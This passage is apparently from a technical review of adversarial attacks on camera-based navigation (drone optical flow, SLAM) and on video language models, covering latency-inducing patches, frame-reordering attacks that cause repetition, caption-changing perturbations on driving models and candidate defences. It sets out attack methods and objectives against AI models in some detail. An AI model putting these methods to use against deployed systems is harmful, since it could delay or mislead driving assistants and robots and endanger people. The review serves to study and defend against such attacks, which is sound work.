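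The simulation supports the claim that a false position can cause a crash, but only for a drone that relies entirely on this camera. Ebine and colleagues did not fly a real drone, and they acknowledge that their steering method is not widely used. They assume the attacker knows the route and can install a large screen or projector along it. They think the attack is unlikely to work outdoors, where they expect few drones to depend on ORB-SLAM3.

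In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori use a smaller patch whose content moves in a fixed direction, and place it where the odometry is most vulnerable. This patch also caused serious deviations, again in simulation.

Ebine and colleagues suggest removing moving objects from the image before matching, among other defences. This should work against a small patch, because the rest of the scene shows how the camera is moving. But when a screen fills most of the view, the filter may misclassify the still surroundings as the moving object.

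### SLAM with learned feature detectors

Some newer SLAM systems find their points with a neural network. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM, which combines a learned detector called GCNv2 with the matching and mapping parts of ORB-SLAM2. Their attacker can alter the video but has no access to the detector's weights.

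The attacker computes the perturbation on an ordinary image classifier, InceptionResNetV2, by taking one step along the sign of its gradient. The size limit $\varepsilon$ ranges from 0.005 to 0.30. If colours run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.10 is about 26 grey levels, which is much more visible than the changes in PCFA.

The researchers used five indoor recordings from TUM, a standard dataset with colour and depth images. The table gives the average position error and the share of frames for which the system found no position.

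| Recording | Error, no attack (m) | Error, ε = 0.10 (m) | Error, ε = 0.30 (m) | Untracked, no attack (%) | Untracked, ε = 0.10 (%) | Untracked, ε = 0.30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| floor | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 45.2 |
| desk | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| desk2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 96.0 |
| room | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 39.1 |

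The position errors seem mild compared with the tracking failures, partly because Gkeka and colleagues used the last known position for each untracked frame. In a small room, that position is never far from the true one, but a robot that kept moving without a position estimate could still hit something.

An attacker doesn't have to alter every frame. In one version of the attack, the attacker altered a frame only if the previous one had taken longer than usual to process, a sign that the system was having difficulty. On the room recording, this affected 39% of the frames and produced an average error of 0.61 metres, almost the same as attacking all of them. The error rose most clearly some time after the attacked stretches, which is consistent with the system building on its earlier estimates. Altering the depth images did even more harm, leaving GCN-SLAM unable to find a position for any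 frame.

The results are hard to attribute to adversarial design, though, because Gkeka and colleagues did not compare their perturbations with random noise of the same size. Two other classifiers produced very similar results, and the researchers' explanation is that noise that changes with every frame scatters the detected points. Random noise might scatter them too.

Tracking also failed erratically. When the attacker altered only the areas around detected objects, 75.8% of frames in the 360 recording were untracked at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, but none were at 0.30. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the attack works.

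The same perturbations disrupted DXSLAM, another system with a learned detector. On the 360 recording, its untracked frames rose from 9.3% to 98.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.10$. Other recordings are weaker evidence because DXSLAM often failed even without an attack. On the room recording, a perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ reduced the untracked frames from 51.7% to 15.8%.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

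A flight controller can compare the camera's estimate with readings from other sensors. Brighente describes how ArduPilot, the open-source project behind ArduCopter, checks satellite positions this way. A Kalman filter predicts the drone's position from its inertial sensors and rejects a satellite measurement that is too far from the prediction. While rejecting measurements, it keeps a circle of uncertainty around the predicted position. If a later measurement falls inside the circle, the filter accepts it and shrinks the circle to its minimum size.

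A filter can apply the same kind of test to optical flow and reject a flow speed that differs too much from the speed predicted by the inertial sensors. This would catch a pattern that suddenly starts to move fast. It works less well against a slow start, because accelerometers measure changes in speed and their small errors add up. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a false speed of 0.3 metres per second after 6 seconds, as much as the attack in the hovering example. An attacker who takes 30 seconds to bring the pattern to that speed needs an acceleration of only 0.01 metres per second squared.

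Once the pattern moves at a constant speed, a drone can't detect it by making a small test movement. The pattern's speed adds to the drone's own, so the movement still changes the flow by the expected amount. A floor that slides steadily produces the same camera and accelerometer readings as a drone that drifts steadily over a still floor. To tell these apart, the drone needs a reference outside the pattern, such as a satellite position, a radio beacon or a distance to a wall.

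Satellite navigation is the obvious check on the camera's position estimate outdoors. Its error is usually a few metres, so a drift of 18 metres in a minute should stand out. However, an attacker can also fake satellite signals and use sound to disturb gyroscopes. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers on attacks against the sensors of robotic vehicles, covers both methods. Fooling several sensors at once is much harder because the false readings have to agree with one another.

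It is uncertain how well existing controllers would cope with false sensor readings. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) notes that drone controllers typically assume their sensor inputs are trustworthy. Quinonez and colleagues say the same of autonomous vehicles in general, and propose checking sensor readings against the physical laws that govern a vehicle's motion. ArduPilot's rejection test can catch a faulty reading, but false readings that change slowly and plausibly can pass.

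### Which vehicles are exposed

Small drones that hover indoors are the most exposed to moving light, because they have no satellite signal, fly low and may depend on optical flow to estimate their horizontal speed. Drones that fly higher are harder to attack this way because their cameras see more ground. If the camera in the hovering example has an image 640 pixels wide, it sees a strip 3.2 metres wide from 2 metres up and 48 metres wide from 30 metres up. A projector would have to light 225 times the area to fill the same share of the higher view, and in daylight its light would also have to be visible against the sunlight.

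Indoor wheeled robots can be vulnerable to attacks on SLAM. Xu and colleagues note that automated guided vehicles often have only a few cheap sensors, and indoor vehicles typically depend on SLAM or inertial sensors for their position. But these vehicles tend to move slowly, which limits the damage from a crash. Wheel sensors also give many of them an independent measure of distance travelled that a projector can't alter.

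Self-driving cars usually carry more sensors, so a false visual position alone is less likely to misdirect them. Chen and colleagues measured errors in the visual SLAM system itself. A car that combines this system with satellite navigation, wheel sensors and lidar could detect the disagreement, but it would still have to determine which sensor was wrong.

Obstacle avoidance can stop a drone from following a false position estimate into a wall, but it often relies on cameras too. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) projected light into the two lenses of a stereo camera to make it detect obstacles that weren't there. Such an attack could make a safe path look blocked while a second attack pushes the drone off course.

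Researchers have tested few of these possibilities on current commercial products. In the review by Xu and colleagues, only one of the camera attacks falsifies a vehicle's own speed, while the rest target objects or lane markings. DroneXL (2026) describes a more recent attack, FlyTrap, on drones that follow people. A patterned umbrella makes the drone's tracker register the person as walking away. The drone flies closer to maintain its following distance, until the attacker can catch it with a net gun. FlyTrap doesn't affect the drone's estimate of its own position, but it similarly exploits a controller that acts on a camera measurement without checking it against another sensor.

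## Models that answer questions about video

A video language model takes a clip and a question in everyday language and returns text. For example, a driving assistant might send the model the last few seconds of front-camera video and ask whether the driver should take over. An attacker can exploit how the model chooses frames and combines information from them, even though it doesn't output a motion field.

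### From frames to words

Processing every frame would take too much computation, so the model first samples the video. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, distinguish three sampling rules. Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals. Similarity-based sampling starts with more frames and drops near-duplicates. Prompt-guided sampling scores frames by their relevance to the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

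An image encoder then turns each sampled frame into feature vectors, and a smaller network converts these into visual tokens that the language model can process alongside the tokens for words. Many models also pool the visual tokens, merging them across space and time to shorten the input. The language model generates an answer one token at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a set limit.

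Each new token requires another pass through the language model, so a longer answer takes more time. RAFT, by contrast, runs a fixed number of updates whatever the frames show, so an attacker who alters its input can make the flow wrong but can't make it take longer to compute.

### What sampling and pooling do to an attack

Suppose a model samples 16 frames at even intervals from a 20-second clip with 600 frames. If an attacker alters one frame at random, there is a 2.7% chance that the model will process it. The 584 unsampled frames can't influence the answer under uniform sampling, but under the other two rules they can still affect which frames the model selects.

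An attacker can also exploit sampling. The sampled frames in this example are about 1.3 seconds apart, so a shorter event can fall between two of them. A car at 72 kilometres an hour travels almost 27 metres in that time.

Pooling over time weakens noise that differs from frame to frame, just as averaging over shifted copies weakens a perturbation in Lao and colleagues' defence. With 16 frames, effects that are unrelated across frames shrink to about a quarter, but a patch that shifts a feature the same way in every frame keeps its full effect.

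A defence that cleans the sampled frames can't recover content from frames the model never sampled. Zhu and colleagues tested eleven such defences on videos in which five models had missed important content. In most of the 825 combinations of model, defence, attack and content, the defence recovered less than 10% of the missed cases. The choice of defence explained only 3.1% of the variation in the results, compared with 25.4% for the choice of model. Most defences failed even when the content appeared in every sampled frame, and Zhu and colleagues traced these failures to the compression of visual tokens.

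One of the eleven, VideoPure, uses RAFT to keep the cleaned frames consistent with the motion between them. It did no better than the others, because frames sampled so far apart no longer show continuous motion.

### A patch that makes the answer very long

In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a universal patch to delay the model's answer. The attacker has the model's weights and trains the patch in advance on public videos. The attacker then adds the same patch to every frame of any new video, usually in the bottom right corner, where it hides little of the road.

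The training objective has three parts. The first rewards the model for producing a long, repetitive text chosen by the attacker, with extra weight on the opening tokens. The second penalises "Yes", "No" and the end marker as the first token. The third discourages the end marker over the first $K$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log\big(1 - p_k(\text{end})\big).$$

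A step adds 2.3 to the sum if the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if that probability is 0.01.

Tang and colleagues attacked three open models whose answers were limited to 512 tokens. The table gives average results on two sets of driving videos, BDDX and D²-City, and on a general set of yes-or-no questions, VideoSimpleQA.

| Videos | Model | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, patch | Seconds, no attack | Seconds, patch |
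|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 | 9.38 |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 | 15.57 |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 | 11.47 |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 3.0 | 163.8 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| D²-City | Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 254.8 | 0.73 | 10.66 |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 233.6 | 0.38 | 6.64 |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 89.4 | 352.2 | 2.72 | 9.69 |
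| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.0 | 169.6 | 1.22 | 6.86 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA-7B | 30.7 | 462.6 | 1.05 | 12.67 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack makes the model more than 15 times slower. That number appears to be the 15.4 seconds that the attack added to Qwen3-VL's answers on BDDX, where the time rose by a factor of 97.

The delay also varies between experiments. On BDDX, a patch 96 pixels wide made Qwen3-VL produce 172.6 tokens in one test, compared with 394.6 in the table and 487.3 in another test. Even a 48-pixel patch added 3.8 seconds. Removing the third part of the objective made little difference, reducing the output from 172.6 to 169.2 tokens.

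Sampling fewer frames made the attack stronger. Cutting the frames from 16 to 8 increased Qwen3-VL's output from 172.6 to 371.4 tokens. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the patch when it has less other information.

### Why the patch outlasts faint noise

Two earlier attacks based on faint noise, both designed for still images, added at most 0.18 seconds in these tests. Tang and colleagues attribute the small increase to sampling and pooling, which they compare to a filter that removes fine detail.

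Pooling over time is probably only part of the reason, because a faint pattern repeated in every frame would survive that averaging too. Contrast seems to matter more. When Tang and colleagues added a faint perturbation instead of replacing the pixels, Qwen3-VL still gave its normal 2-token answer. A patch can use the full range of colours, so it can change the features beneath it much more than a faint perturbation can.

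A patch trained on BDDX worked on D²-City, where LLaVA-NeXT-Video produced 486.6 tokens, but was much less effective on VideoSimpleQA, where the model produced only 63. Tang and colleagues changed only the dataset in these tests, not the model, so the results provide no evidence of black-box transfer. They also inserted the patch digitally and didn't test a printed one.

For still images, an attacker can slow a model down without access to its weights. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful patches using only the length of each finished answer. With at most 500 queries per service, they made commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take 1.82 to 2.29 times as long as usual to answer.

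### From a long answer to a late warning

Tang and colleagues also simulated a driving assistant that receives a continuous video stream and can't start a new request until it has finished the last one. If requests arrive every $\Delta t$ seconds and request $t$ takes $\tau_t$ seconds to process, its total delay is

$$\tau_t^{\text{total}} = \tau_t + \max\big(0,\; \tau_{t-1}^{\text{total}} - \Delta t\big).$$

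For example, if an attack makes each answer take 11 seconds and a new request arrives every 2 seconds, the first three answers arrive 11, 20 and 29 seconds after their requests. Without the attack, each answer takes 0.4 seconds and is finished before the next request arrives.

Tang and colleagues allow 2.72 seconds for a driver to regain control and count a safety violation when the model uses up too much of the remaining time. The attack caused such violations in their simulation, which measured delays but did not include a car that braked or crashed.

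The queue also grows because the assistant keeps outdated requests, which is a poor design choice. If it dropped them, it would still answer late, but the delay would not keep growing.

A stricter limit on the answer's length would help even more. Qwen3-VL takes about 0.04 seconds per extra token on BDDX, so a limit of 10 tokens would reduce the added delay from 15.4 seconds to about 0.3. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* notes that such a limit directly bounds the work of generating text and doesn't require detecting the attack. The limit suits yes-or-no questions but would cut off legitimate descriptions. It also doesn't restore the correct answer, so the car still needs a safe response to a nonsensical one.

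Tang and colleagues tried only one countermeasure, a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. It didn't help, and the answers became slightly longer.

### Repetition without changing a pixel

In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) changed which frames a model received and in what order, without altering the pixels. They added, deleted or replaced one or two sampled frames, using other frames from the same video. They also reversed or shuffled the sequence. They used shuffling as an attack, although Hwang and colleagues had used it to protect action classifiers.

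The study covers 10 open models and 10,000 videos. Cao and colleagues attacked videos that a model had described without repetition, trying up to 30 altered versions of each. They succeeded on 40% to 83% of videos with VideoLLaMA2 and 28% to 72% with InternVL3.5-8B, depending on the type of change. The highest success rate for any model was 98%.

These rates make the attack look more severe than it is. An attempt counts as a success if any sequence of five tokens appears twice in a description, so repeating "the man in the black jacket" can be enough. On unaltered videos, VideoLLaMA2 repeated itself in 15% of descriptions but reached the limit of 1,024 tokens in only 2%. The success rates don't show how many attacked descriptions reached that limit, so they are weak evidence that the attack can block a service.

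An attack's success also depends on the number of attempts. If each altered version had a 5% chance of causing repetition, independently of the others, at least one of 30 attempts would succeed 79% of the time. Reversing a video allows only one attempt, and it was the least successful attack.

Cao and colleagues link the extra repetition to disrupted similarity between neighbouring frames, citing a correlation of 0.81 across eight kinds of change. That correlation depends almost entirely on shuffling, which reduced the similarity most and was the only change that lowered the repetition rate. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −0.2.

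In a more convincing experiment, replacing 2 of 32 frames with frames from a different video raised one model's repetition rate from 8% to 17%. Blurring, masking or adding noise to the same two frames raised it by at most 2 percentage points, so an abrupt change of content increases repetition more than poor image quality does.

Every frame can be genuine, so a defence that looks for patches or noise would find nothing. A secure record of each frame's time and position could reveal the change. The attack also has to affect the set of frames that the model samples, or their order. Deleting one frame from a 600-frame video, for example, would barely change a uniform sample of 16 frames.

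### Defences against repetition

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that a model has already used. On unaltered videos, Cao and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.2 cut ShareGPT4Video's repetition rate from 82% to 27%. A penalty of 1.3 cut another model's rate from 61% to 10% but made its descriptions less accurate. In one case, the model stopped repeating itself but described groceries and a phone that weren't in the video.

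They also tried resending the video in a different form whenever a description was repetitive. Using up to four forms, including shuffled and reversed versions, fixed 41% of those descriptions. Very short answers don't need this protection because they have no room for repetition.

The penalty also weakens deliberate attacks on still images. Xing and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.2 shortened answers about attacked images by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. However, it changed 94 of 100 answers about unaltered images on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3. Stopping the model when it began to repeat itself shortened answers about attacked images by 27% on Qwen3-VL and 36% on InternVL3. Compressing, blurring or otherwise transforming the image reduced the added delay on Qwen3-VL from 142% to between 50% and 75%.

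### Changing what a driving model describes

An attack from October 2026 aims at the content of the answer. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, first generate several captions for a driving video and select the 60 frames that match them best. The attack then has two stages:

- The spatial stage perturbs detected objects, such as cars, so that their features no longer match the captions. It changes each colour value by up to 32 grey levels.
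- The temporal stage perturbs areas where the detected objects move, by up to 16 grey levels. It makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike, so it breaks the video's coherence over time instead of preserving it.

The attacker computes both perturbations on other models and relies on them transferring to the target. The targets are two general models, Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and Dolphins, a model adapted to driving. The table gives success rates on 800 videos from BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes, two driving datasets, with plain PGD included for comparison.

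| Target | PGD, BDD100K (%) | Spatial stage, BDD100K (%) | Both stages, BDD100K (%) | Spatial stage, nuScenes (%) | Both stages, nuScenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 47.2 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.8 | 45.0 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 36.2 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

The attack's reported successes are weak evidence that it makes driving unsafe. An attack counts as successful if the word overlap between the descriptions before and after it is below 0.5. Two descriptions with 10 different words each, 6 of them shared, have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, and would count as a success even if they meant the same thing. Bin Jahlan and colleagues didn't measure how much random noise of the same size changes the wording, so such noise may have been enough to produce some of the successes.

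The benefit of targeting time is uncertain too. The second stage adds its perturbation to the first, and the structural similarity to the original BDD100K frames falls from 0.93 to 0.82. A larger perturbation alone might explain some of the gain, and the attack on Dolphins showed no gain with BDD100K. The frame selection can't explain the nuScenes results, because those scenes have only about 40 frames each and the method selects 60.

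Some of the changes matter. In one example, Dolphins described a car as moving forward and then stopping, but after the attack it described the car only as driving forward. Bin Jahlan and colleagues didn't measure how often such errors occurred or whether they would change a driving decision, and they didn't test any defences.

### Wrong words and wrong motion

False motion of 2 pixels per frame can make a hovering drone drift, but it would probably not change a model's answer about whether the car ahead has stopped. But when an answer does change, one wrong word can reverse a decision based on it.

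Software can test a flow field directly by warping one frame onto the next, but it has no equivalent test for a sentence that a model writes about a video. A car could check some statements, such as a claim that the road is clear, against lidar or radar data.

The three attack studies used open models, recorded video and, in one case, simulated delays. None attacked a vehicle. Tang and colleagues mention Wayve, Tesla and Li Auto as companies that increasingly use manual takeover, but they don't show that a video language model makes the takeover decision in these companies' cars. The studies therefore don't establish whether such a model influences steering or braking in any production vehicle.

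In robotics research, related models choose actions directly. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes FreezeVLA, an attack that uses a single altered image to make such models stop acting and ignore further instructions. It succeeded in an average of 76.2% of cases across three models.

The harm from a late or missing answer depends on the rest of the system. It may be small if a car uses the model only for advice and brakes through a separate, faster program. But if the car waits for the answer before braking, at 72 kilometres an hour it would travel more than 300 metres during the longest delay in the VidDoS table.
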